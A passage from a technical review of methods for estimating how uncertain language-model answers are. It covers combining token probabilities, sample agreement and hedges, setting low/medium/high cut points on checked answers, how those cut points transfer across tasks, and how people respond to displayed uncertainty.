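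| Rule | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Highest uncertainty decides, rescaled | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Vote | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Average, raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average, rescaled | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model, calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
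| Decision tree | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Voting did worse than the best single score in every column, even though a count over 19 scores keeps far more detail than a count over three. Averaging raw scores did even worse for Llama, because scores with large values dominate the average. Rescaling the scores fixed this on trivia but not on school mathematics. Only the linear model matched or beat the best single score everywhere. The decision tree did badly, probably because 100 answers are too few for it.

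These 19 scores cover much more than the three cues, and for Llama they include measures taken from the model's internal activations. The order of the rules is more likely to carry over than the size of the gains.

In reasoning models, Del and colleagues got larger gains from a simpler combination, an equal-weight average of agreement and the model's stated confidence. With two samples per question, the average reached an AUROC of 0.842 in mathematics, against 0.734 for stated confidence and 0.706 for agreement from the same two samples. It scored 0.802 in other science subjects and 0.749 in the humanities. In all three areas, this two-sample average beat either signal alone computed from eight samples, and changing the weights made little difference as long as both signals were included.

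As the formula above would predict, the gain was largest where the two signals were least correlated, which was in mathematics and with few samples. Agreement from two samples is also so coarse that another signal could help a lot.

However, hedges may not complement agreement as well as stated confidence does. Del and colleagues also had a model read the reasoning trace and judge confidence from its hedging language. In every subject area, this was the weakest of the six confidence-scoring methods they tried.

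### A fixed product of probability and agreement

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, propose a rule of the same name that needs no checked answers. It multiplies uncertainty from token probabilities by the average dissimilarity between the response and the samples:

U = u_prob × (1/m) × Σ_j (1 − g(y, s_j)),

where g is the similarity of response y to sample s_j, from 0 to 1. One version uses the negative average token log-probability for u_prob. In the composer example this is 0.338, and if g is 1 for the same year and 0 otherwise, the average dissimilarity is 0.4. The product is 0.135. Without "probably" it falls to 0.077, so the product is also sensitive to the deleted word.

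Vashurin and colleagues compare the response with each sample, but not the samples with each other. Their results got worse when they averaged over all pairs instead, which supports measuring doubt about the response itself and not only the spread of answers.

They tested CoCoA on question answering, translation and summarisation with the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. The figures below are averages over the three models, for responses generated by choosing the most probable next token at every step. Again, 0 is random order and 1 is perfect order.

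| Score | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.420 | 0.421 | 0.243 |
| Deg (variation among samples) | 0.437 | 0.320 | 0.140 |
| Product using perplexity | 0.490 | 0.487 | 0.301 |

The product improved on perplexity for every model and task in this comparison, which is good evidence that the two cues carry different information in base models. But post-training changes token probabilities, so the same gain may not appear in the models most people use.

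Vashurin and colleagues also found that adding the two uncertainties worked less well than multiplying them. They attribute this to the interaction between the cues, but scale may also play a part. Doubling one of the uncertainties for every answer gives it more influence on the sum but doesn't change how the product ranks the answers. The comparison would have been fairer if the two had been put on the same scale before being added.

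### Hedging combined with semantic entropy

Ji and colleagues tested the combination closest to a hedge plus sample variation. They used a judge model to score how uncertain each sampled answer sounded, then averaged the scores for each question to measure verbal uncertainty. They fitted a logistic regression on verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy to predict *hallucinations*, or false answers presented as fact. The table gives AUROC.

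| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Verbal uncertainty | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Open | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| Mistral 7B, NQ-Open | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
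| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ-Open | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

The combination beat semantic entropy alone in all nine cases, by 0.055 on average. Much of that gain comes from the last row, where semantic entropy did about as well as guessing. Compared with the better of the two scores in each row, the average gain was only 0.018.

A cue has to be informative as well as different from the others to improve the combination, so low correlation did not guarantee a gain. For Llama, the correlation between the two scores fell from 0.59 on TriviaQA to 0.05 on PopQA, and the gain from combining them, compared with using the better score alone, rose from 0.005 to 0.045. For Qwen, the correlation fell similarly, from 0.57 to 0.08, but the gain disappeared.

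Ji and colleagues counted refusals as not hallucinated, and on PopQA Llama refused 43% of questions and Qwen 37%. A score based on wording can easily identify refusals, so some of its usefulness there may come from detecting refusals rather than hedged answers. The verbal score also needed several samples and a judge, which takes much more computation than searching one response for "probably".

### Combinations fitted on checked answers

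In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (August 2026), Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard report the most thorough test of fitted combinations. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on nine datasets. Five had short-answer questions on mathematics, facts and reading comprehension, two had programming problems, and two asked for a paragraph about a river or an edible mushroom. They scored each claim in the paragraphs separately.

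They drew ten samples per prompt and computed up to about 20 scores for each response. They fitted four ways of combining the scores on 70% of each dataset: a weighted average, a logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees. They tested the combinations on the other 30% and repeated this with 25 random splits.

The best fitted combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 pairings of model and test set, with the two programming datasets pooled. The differences were small in the two exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash on one mathematics set (0.85 against 0.86) and GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA (both 0.78 after rounding). Over the 20 short-answer pairings, average AUROC rose from 0.788 to 0.819. The best combination also had the lowest calibration error in 29 of the 32 pairings.

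Chauhan and colleagues point out that they used the test answers to choose the best single score, which makes it harder to beat. But they also report whichever of the four combinations did best. Logistic regression, which they recommend as the default, gives a more realistic picture because it is one method chosen in advance. It still did well, beating the best single score in 25 pairings, matching it in five and trailing it in two when their full results are rounded to two decimals.

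The gains began at about 100 checked answers. The weighted average often levelled off by 100 to 200 and logistic regression by 200 to 300, while the tree-based methods needed more. But for an accurate model, 100 answers may contain few mistakes to learn from. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 93% of one mathematics set right, so 100 of its answers would include about seven wrong ones. A developer with such a model should probably count the wrong answers as well as the total checked.

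Fitted combinations also carried over fairly well to a related dataset. They beat the best single score in 23 of 28 such tests, tied in two and lost in three. Their AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of combinations fitted on the target dataset. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer from mathematics to factual questions, for example, or from one model to another.

### Text-only and probability-only inputs

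Chauhan and colleagues repeated the short-answer tests with restricted inputs. A combination of text-only scores beat the best single text-only score in 19 of 20 pairings, but a combination of token-probability scores from one response beat the best single score of that kind in only 11. This is consistent with the problem of overlap, since the average, minimum and entropy all summarise the same token probabilities.

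These counts compare each combination only with its own ingredients. Averaging the AUROC of the best combinations over the five short-answer datasets and the two models in each family shows how the input types compare:

| Inputs | Gemini models | GPT models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities only | 0.686 | 0.772 |
| Text only | 0.798 | 0.775 |
| All scores | 0.837 | 0.801 |

One response with token probabilities was about as useful as ten extra samples for the GPT models, but much worse for the Gemini models. The difference was largest on SimpleQA, where the best probability score reached 0.842 for GPT-4o but only 0.542 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, little better than guessing. A rule that gives token probability a fixed weight would therefore work well for one family but poorly for the other.

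The advantage of using all scores comes partly from P(True), and not only from combining probabilities with samples. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when shown its own answer. On one mathematics set, P(True) alone scored 0.861 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.785 for the best text-only combination. It is not one of the three cues, and it requires another call to the model.

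Adding more inputs can also lower the score. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the text-only combination scored 0.857 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the full combination scored 0.822.

### Does the fixed product still help?

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes CoCoA as a strong upper bound on what can be done with a finished answer, but possibly too computationally demanding where speed matters. Chauhan and colleagues rate it less highly and report that it was never the top scorer, which is true only if fitted combinations are included. Among the single scores in their tables, CoCoA was the best in at least three pairings, all with Gemini models.

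Chauhan and colleagues also changed the formula. The original multiplies two uncertainties, so a response looks safe if either uncertainty is near 0. They multiply two confidences instead, which makes a response look doubtful if either confidence is near 0. For example, one response might have a probability of 0.99 and agreement of 0.2, and another might have 0.6 for both. If uncertainty is 1 minus confidence, the product of uncertainties is 0.008 for the first response and 0.16 for the second, so the first looks safer. The products of confidences are 0.20 and 0.36, so the second looks safer. Multiplying confidences seems the more cautious choice for a label meant to catch doubtful answers.

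Their version directly tests combining just two cues without fitting, by multiplying the average-probability score by the similarity score. To two decimals, the product beat both scores in nine of the 20 short-answer pairings, tied with the better one in five, and did worse than it in six. The product gained as much as 0.06 for the Gemini models but never more than 0.01 for the GPT models.

### The missing test of hedges

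Chauhan and colleagues included the model's stated confidence among their inputs but did not count hedging words, so their results do not show whether hedges add anything when a system has token probabilities and samples. Ji and colleagues came closer to testing this, but they did not include token probability as a separate input and relied on a judge.

Hedges can be useful on their own if a developer fits a confidence value to each one. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) first scored responses with a table of 115 uncertainty expressions and the probabilities that people attach to them. This worked better than guessing in seven of eight tests, but worse for GPT-4o on GSM8K. They then learned a value for each expression from checked answers, favouring similar values for similar expressions. They report that the fitted values clearly beat other methods based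 on a single response and came close to methods that need repeated sampling.

A classifier should probably learn how much weight to give a hedge, and whether the hedge makes a right answer more or less likely. With only 100 checked answers, most hedging expressions would appear too rarely for the classifier to learn a reliable weight for each, so a single yes-or-no input for whether an answer contains a hedge is more practical.

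Counting hedges also ignores how strong each one is. Under the invented cut points above, two uses of "probably" would count as high uncertainty and one "possibly" as medium, which is hard to justify because "possibly" expresses more doubt. Duan and colleagues instead average the values of the hedges in a response, citing research that listeners do the same.

A developer can easily test whether hedging adds to the other two cues by fitting two logistic regressions on the same set of checked answers. One would use agreement and the probability of the answer's content tokens, and the other would also use whether the answer hedges. If the second doesn't rank held-out answers better than the first, the label is better without the hedging cue.

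## Turning a score into low, medium or high

A developer needs two cut points to turn a numerical score, such as an agreement rate, an average token log-probability or a fitted combination of cues, into three levels. Small differences in the score can then change the label. If agreement of 0.8 or more counts as low uncertainty, one sample out of ten can decide whether a response is labelled low or medium.

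### What the three levels can mean

"High uncertainty" might mean that a response is among the most doubtful in its batch, that responses with this label are right less than half the time, or that a person should check the response before anyone uses it.

A developer can rank the answers in a batch without checking any of them, but the ranks don't show how accurate the answers are. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, had GPT-4o judge whether 100,000 news items were good or bad for a company's share price. They sorted the verdicts by how far each one's token probability was from 0.5 and compared them with the share price's movement that day. The most confident fifth were right more often, about 64.7% of the time against about 51% for the least confident fifth. But if a developer labelled the most confident fifth "low uncertainty", more than a third of those verdicts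 would be wrong.

A ranking can still be enough to act on. In a related test, Chen and colleagues simulated trading on overnight news and used a cut point to split the model's predictions into high-confidence and low-confidence groups. Trading on every prediction gave an average excess return of 40% a year, and trading only on the high-confidence group gave 50%. The low-confidence group returned −10%, which was not significantly different from zero.

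*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) argues that cut points have a consistent meaning only when scores are calibrated. This is right when a label stands for a range of accuracy, but too strong for the other two meanings a label can have. For example, a rule that sends the most doubtful tenth of answers to a person works with any score that ranks answers well, even if it isn't calibrated.

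### An example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a developer labels 1,000 answers and then has people check them all. The numbers are invented.

| Label | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Share of all errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 600 | 540 | 60 | 90% | 23% |
| Medium | 240 | 156 | 84 | 65% | 33% |
| High | 160 | 48 | 112 | 30% | 44% |

Pairing each of the 744 right answers with each of the 256 wrong ones gives 190,464 pairs. The right answer has the lower uncertainty label in 123,312 pairs, and the two labels tie in 50,880. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.78, which is fairly good. Even so, 60 of the 256 wrong answers are labelled low, and a reader who trusts that label will accept them.

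Whether this is good enough depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose checking an answer costs £2, letting a wrong one through costs £10, and the checker catches every error. Checking then saves money whenever the chance of an error is above 20%, so a person should check the answers labelled medium or high and skip those labelled low. They would read 400 answers to find 196 errors. If a wrong answer costs £50, checking saves money above 4%, so a person should check every answer and the labels save no work.

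### By hand, by thirds or by target accuracy

Setting cut points by hand is quick and needs no data, but a round number such as 0.8 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of accuracy. It also means different things for different scoring methods. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that a cut point tuned for one method performed substantially worse with another, because the methods' scores are distributed differently.

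Cutting the data into thirds fixes the amount of work, which suits a team that can read only a limited number of answers a day. But a third of every batch is then labelled high uncertainty, even if nearly all of the batch is right. If the 1,000 answers above were cut into thirds, and accuracy were uniform within each of the original labels, the new low, medium and high groups would be 90%, 85% and 48% accurate. Low and medium would barely differ, and the answers that were only 30% accurate would no longer have their own label.

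The remaining approach is to pick a target accuracy and find the cut point that meets it on a set of checked answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested a careful version of this on multiple-choice questions. The target was at most 10% wrong answers among those the system accepted. The score was the negative log-probability of the chosen option.

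They took 100 candidate cut points, spread evenly through the checked answers. For each candidate, they counted the n answers with scores at or below it and the k errors among those answers. They then computed an upper limit on the true error rate,

U = the 95th percentile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution,

and kept the most permissive cut point for which U was at most 10%. The limit allows for bad luck in the checked set. With 100 accepted answers, for example, four errors pass and five do not, although five errors would be a rate of only 5%.

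This procedure accepted 85% of Qwen3-4B's answers in a test on 1,172 school science questions, half used to set the cut point and half to test it. The accepted answers had an average error rate of 7.0%, compared with 12.6% for all the model's answers. The procedure accepted only 29% of answers from Gemma-3-4B, whose scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

The guarantee was weaker than intended. Over 500 random splits of the data, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of splits, depending on the model, when the limit was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of checked answers. Another likely cause is that they tried 100 cut points and kept the most permissive one that passed, which made it more likely that the chosen cut point had passed by chance. The error rate in the test half also varies by chance.

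A three-level label needs a second accuracy target, which a developer should check on the medium answers alone. In the 1,000-answer example, the medium answers are 65% accurate, but pooling them with the low answers gives 83%.

Mistakes in marking answers right or wrong also affect how many answers the system accepts. When Salem and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the marks for Qwen3-4B, the share of accepted answers fell from 85% to 57%. With 10% flipped, it fell to 8.5%. They consider this a safe way to fail, because the system withholds more answers and does not let more errors through. That is true of random flips, which mostly turn right answers into apparent errors. A lenient checker who marks wrong answers as right would make the system accept more answers and let more errors through.

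### How many checked answers each level needs

If a level has accuracy p on n checked answers, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 checked answers at 90% accuracy, the margin is about 6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 84% to 96%. The margins below are for the three accuracies in the example.

| Checked answers in the level | Low (90%) | Medium (65%) | High (30%) |
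| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | ±12 | ±19 | ±18 |
| 100 | ±6 | ±9 | ±9 |
| 400 | ±3 | ±5 | ±4 |

The total number of checked answers can be misleading. A random 100 of the 1,000 answers would include only about 16 labelled high, with a margin of about 22 points, though the formula is rough for small samples. Drawing 100 answers from each level avoids this problem.

Using the same answers to choose the cut points and to measure accuracy makes the labels look more accurate than they are, because the cut points are fitted partly to chance features of those answers. A developer should set aside some checked answers for measuring accuracy.

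With the upper limit on the error rate that Salem and colleagues use, a cut point needs at least 29 accepted answers to meet a 10% target, even if none of them is wrong. With 25 error-free answers, the limit is still 11%. In their test with Llama 3.1 8B, the system accepted 28% of answers with 50 checked answers from the science set, 56% with 100, 68% with 250 and 70% with 500. A few hundred checked answers therefore seem worth the effort, with little gain after that.

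### Cut points on new questions

A developer often has a set of checked answers to one kind of question and wants to label answers to another kind. Bakman and colleagues tested how well cut points chosen on one kind of question work on another, using the same 19 uncertainty scores and two models (Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini) as in their comparison of combination rules. The questions came from two factual sets, TriviaQA and NaturalQA, and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

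They set cut points on 500 answers and tested them on 1,000 others, repeating the experiment five times. For each target share r* of wrong answers to catch, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, they found the cut point that caught that share in the 500 answers. They then measured the share r that it caught in the other 1,000. The *average recall error* is the mean of |r* − r| over the targets.

The next table shows this error when the test questions came from TriviaQA. Semantic entropy and Deg both measure variation among samples.

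| Score | Llama: cut on TriviaQA | Llama: NaturalQA | Llama: GSM8K | GPT: cut on TriviaQA | GPT: NaturalQA | GPT: GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Deg | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |

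For Llama's average log-probability, the error more than tripled when the cut points came from mathematics. A developer aiming to catch 80% of the wrong answers might catch 70% or 90%, and the average error does not show which. The gap could also exceed ten points, because targets close to 0% or 100% leave little room for error and pull the average down.

Using cut points from another dataset hurt results much less with GPT-4o-mini's log-probabilities. On TriviaQA, cut points from NaturalQA even gave better results than TriviaQA's own, so differences of about 0.02 for this model probably mean little.

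The results were similar when the test questions came from GSM8K:

| Score | Llama: cut on GSM8K | Llama: TriviaQA | GPT: cut on GSM8K | GPT: TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average log-probability | 0.022 | 0.102 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.020 | 0.068 | 0.026 | 0.063 |
| Deg | 0.024 | 0.160 | 0.024 | 0.130 |
| Stated confidence | 0.231 | 0.216 | 0.077 | 0.142 |

Semantic entropy was the steadiest of these four scores. Deg was the most surprising, because it did very well in Ou and colleagues' comparison of 21 methods, but its cut point transferred badly between facts and mathematics. Good ranking within one task evidently doesn't mean that a cut point will work on another. Stated confidence did badly for Llama even when the cut point came from the same dataset as the test questions. This may be because models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so moving the cut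 point past one of them sharply changes the share of flagged answers.

Bakman and colleagues conclude that only three of the 19 scores kept errors to 0.10 or less in every setting. The three were semantic entropy, a log-probability average that gives important tokens more weight, and *eccentricity*, which measures how far the samples lie from their common centre. By their own figures, however, a version of eccentricity that scores a single response also stayed under the limit, at 0.098.

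### When errors become more common

The accuracy of a level depends directly on how common wrong answers are, unlike the share of wrong answers caught, which the Bakman experiment measures. Suppose the developer in the 1,000-answer example moves to harder questions, where only half of the answers are right. If the label works exactly as before, 73% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones still get the label low. The AUROC remains 0.78, but the accuracy of the low group falls from 90% to 76%, the medium group from 65% to 39%, and the high group from 30% to 13%.

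*HalluScan* (2026) reports an extreme case of this. Its models gave wrong answers to 93% of the scientific questions but only 2.5% of the common-sense ones. The researchers tuned cut points to maximise *F1*, a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Cut points tuned on error-prone subjects scored 0.82 to 0.85 on other error-prone subjects but 0.06 on common sense. Part of that drop comes from F1, because when only 2.5% of answers are wrong, flagging every answer would score about 0.05.

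Salem and colleagues found a milder version of the problem within one dataset. They set a cut point on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. Using a separate cut point for each difficulty group reduced both figures to 0%. They had defined difficulty by the same score they applied the cut points to, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they defined difficulty by another model's score, a single cut point still failed in 31% and 36% of trials, while separate cut points failed in 2%.

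Changing the prompt can make a cut point as unreliable as changing the questions can. More formal wording hardly affected Qwen3-4B. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the answers accepted at the old cut point had a 20.3% error rate, twice the target. A new cut point lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but it also lowered the share of answers accepted from 67% to 36%.

### Other tests of transfer

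Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, tested how well a cut point chosen on one question set works on another. They ran 96 of these tests for each score, covering four question sets, four small models and two ways of marking answers. They chose each cut point to maximise the share of errors caught plus the share of right answers passed, then averaged those two shares on the new question set. Semantic entropy reached 64.5% and the lowest token probability 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

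Qiao and colleagues' own score reached 69.3% accuracy in the transfer test. It averages token probabilities within each word, then averages each pair of neighbouring words and takes the lowest result. For "It was probably 1874.", the lowest pair is "probably 1874.", with a value of 0.58. Taking the single lowest word did just as well (69.6%), so most of the benefit seems to come from working with words rather than tokens. Qiao and colleagues don't report results for cut points tuned and tested on the same question set, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy was lost by moving the cut points to a different set.

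Cut points transferred better in two studies of long factual answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* used two datasets, and taking the cut point from the other dataset lowered the F1 of scores for individual claims by at most 0.028. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set cut points on one collection of answers and found that error rates on another broadly matched the targets, especially the strict ones. Both studies moved cut points between fairly similar tasks, which probably explains much of their success.

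Cut points can carry over between similar question sets, but a developer should check them again after changing the model, the prompt or the kind of question. Chen and colleagues regularly re-estimate the cut point from a moving window of data. This suits a system whose answers are soon checked for correctness.

### Verbal scales with defined levels

Other fields have long attached fixed probability ranges to words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines likelihood terms this way for its reports. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out a similar scale for United States intelligence agencies.

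| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

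The same word can cover different ranges of probability on different scales. In the 1,000-answer example, a medium answer has a 65% chance of being right, which is "likely" on the intelligence scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. A developer who uses the words low, medium and high should therefore publish the accuracy range for each.

Both organisations also separate the probability of a claim from confidence in the evidence behind it. The IPCC rates confidence from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. The intelligence directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A single three-level label can't show both. A label of "low" looks the same whether its cut point was tested on 2,000 similar answers or guessed. Stating the number of checked answers next to the accuracy range would help readers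 tell the difference.

### Models that choose their own level

A developer can skip cut points and ask the model to choose a level, as Rahgozar and Mortezaagha did with their medical screener. *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with four others. Three models classified texts by stance, political ideology or the framing of gun violence. In one method the models rated their confidence as none, low, medium, high or absolute, and in another they gave a number from 0 to 100. A third method used the gap between the log-probabilities of the two most probable category labels.

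Farr and colleagues ranked the classifications from least to most confident and measured how quickly a person reading down the list would find the errors. Random order scores 50, and a perfect order would score roughly 80 to 90, depending on the model and task. The table shows their results averaged over the three tasks.

| Score | GPT-4o | Flan UL2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen level | 60.2 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
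| Stated number | 63.3 | 48.9 | 52.9 |
| Gap in log-probability | 65.9 | 63.7 | 62.9 |

The two open models chose levels that were barely better than random order. Farr and colleagues suggest that such models do better with words than with numbers, but the difference is small and neither works well. GPT-4o did better with numbers. All three models are old, and current ones may choose levels more sensibly.

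The log-probability gap worked reasonably well for every model, and adding up the gaps of models that chose the same category worked better on average. Checking the 20% of Flan UL2's stance classifications with the lowest combined scores found about half of its errors. Since 24% of all its stance classifications were wrong, about six in ten of those checked would have needed correcting.

### How people respond to displayed uncertainty

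Even with well-chosen cut points, a label is useful only if it changes what people do. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a single percentage for the whole answer, which is the display closest to a low, medium or high label. A third saw a diagram with a percentage for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw words shaded by their token probability. The table gives the averages, with participants' confidence in their own answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

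| Display | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

No display made people significantly more or less accurate. Shading individual words made them agree with the model more often, although a warning should make them agree less. Scores for the whole answer and for reasoning steps lowered people's confidence in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the model.

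Participants also checked answers less when they saw the reasoning-step display. They clicked links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web in 25% of cases, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that a clear diagram let people judge reliability without outside sources. That would be worrying if the displayed percentages were wrong, and the researchers note that models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident.

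Encouragingly, people who saw the whole-answer percentage reported using web search more often when the model was wrong (51% of questions) than when it was right (40%). There was no significant difference in the group without uncertainty information.

The displays differed in design as well as in level of detail. Their scores also came from different sources: the percentages for whole answers and reasoning steps came from asking the model, while the shading came from token probabilities. The researchers defend this as realistic, but the level of detail may not have caused the differences in results. They also did not test a three-level label, or scores with cut points set on checked answers, either of which might have worked better.

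Wording may also matter. The study cites earlier work by Kim and colleagues, in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but" made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. Impersonal statements of uncertainty worked less well. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, design guidance that draws on the same work, recommends first-person phrases but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with the system's actual users.

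## Confident errors and harmless variation

The case for labelling answers from surface cues rests on four claims:

1. The cues show how spread out the model's output is.
2. Spread in the output reflects spread over different answers.
3. Spread over different answers reflects missing knowledge.
4. Missing knowledge goes with error.

The composer example fits all of these claims. Ten samples give three different years, which suggests that the model never learned the date well, so a reader has good reason to doubt "1874". But each claim has exceptions, which lead to two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a right answer labelled medium or high uncertainty. A *confident error* is a wrong answer whose cues indicate low uncertainty, and it usually does more harm because readers are unlikely to check it.

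A defender of the label can reply that it only needs to correlate usefully with error. Even if every claim sometimes fails, answers labelled high uncertainty may still be wrong far more often than those labelled low. The strength of this reply depends on how common the exceptions are.

### Instructions to sound confident

The cues can change while the model's knowledge stays the same, such as when a prompt tells the model to sound confident. Such a prompt directly discourages hedges, but Bakman and colleagues found that it also weakens other scores. They tested how well their 19 scores ranked answers to trivia questions and school mathematics problems, with and without this kind of instruction. They wrote a plain request for direct answers for Llama 3 8B and used an automated search to find a similar request for GPT-4o-mini.

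Scores based on token probabilities degraded most in GPT-4o-mini. Scores based on agreement among samples degraded least, possibly because the instruction mainly changed how the model worded its answers. Typing errors and earlier conversation turns did little harm to most scores.

The automated search probably makes the GPT-4o-mini result worse than a typical instruction would. But developers may well ask for a confident tone as a matter of style, and those who do should choose cut points with that request in the prompt.

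### One answer in several wordings

Variation in wording can look like variation in answers, and it can also make a model write the wrong answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about St Basil's Cathedral. The first tokens that could start the right answer were "Saint", with a probability of 0.244, "C", with 0.131, and "St", with 0.115, which add up to about half of the probability. But the most probable single token was "Mos", apparently the start of "Moscow", with 0.312, so a program that always takes the most probable token wrote the wrong answer.

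The cues would probably catch this error. The first token's probability of 0.312 is low enough to suggest uncertainty on its own, and at temperature 1 only about three in ten samples would begin with the same token.

### Questions with several valid answers

A model may spread probability over different answers even when it isn't missing knowledge. In the earlier example, each of the five desert animals has a probability of 0.2. A model guessing blindly among five birth years also gives each year a probability of 0.2, so the probabilities alone can't distinguish the two cases.

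Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that uncertainty scores that work well on unambiguous questions become close to random on ambiguous ones. The drop was less extreme in *Why Don't You Know?*, the experiment with 539 question triplets, but combining cues did not prevent it. On that experiment's 0-to-1 ranking scale, CoCoA's product of perplexity and sample dissimilarity fell from 0.580 on single-answer questions to 0.393 on those with several valid answers. Harmless variation raises both measures as if it were uncertainty, so multiplying them can't correct the error. The score for the model's stated confidence fell furthest, from 0.611 to 0.262, although it remained competitive for GPT-4.1.

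Information about the question seems to help predict errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combined uncertainty scores with a signal of how ambiguous each question was. This improved error prediction for every model, score and dataset in the study, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA.

A developer can also clarify the question and sample again. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarification greatly reduced uncertainty on questions the method had classed as ambiguous, but had little effect where the model lacked knowledge. If samples for the Super Bowl question stop switching between 2017 and 2018 once the developer asks for the calendar year, the question's ambiguity caused the spread.

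This check depends on someone noticing that the question is unclear, and the label may not prompt them to, because models tend to answer vague questions consistently. *Why Don't You Know?* created such questions by removing key context, usually replacing a specific name with a vague expression. Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.589 on single-answer questions to 0.444 when vague ones were mixed in. Scores also got worse in a small additional test of text-based methods on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, so the problem isn't confined to older models.

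What a system should do about uncertainty also depends on the source. It should look the answer up if the model lacks knowledge, and ask the user what they meant if the question is vague. If the question has several good answers, it needs to do neither. A label of "high" doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Missing knowledge can also produce no spread in a model's answers. Ji and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 "What is a third divided by a half?" The correct answer is (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3. The model took "a third" to mean 3, calculated 3 ÷ 0.5 and answered 6. Semantic entropy over ten further samples was 0.0, the lowest possible value.

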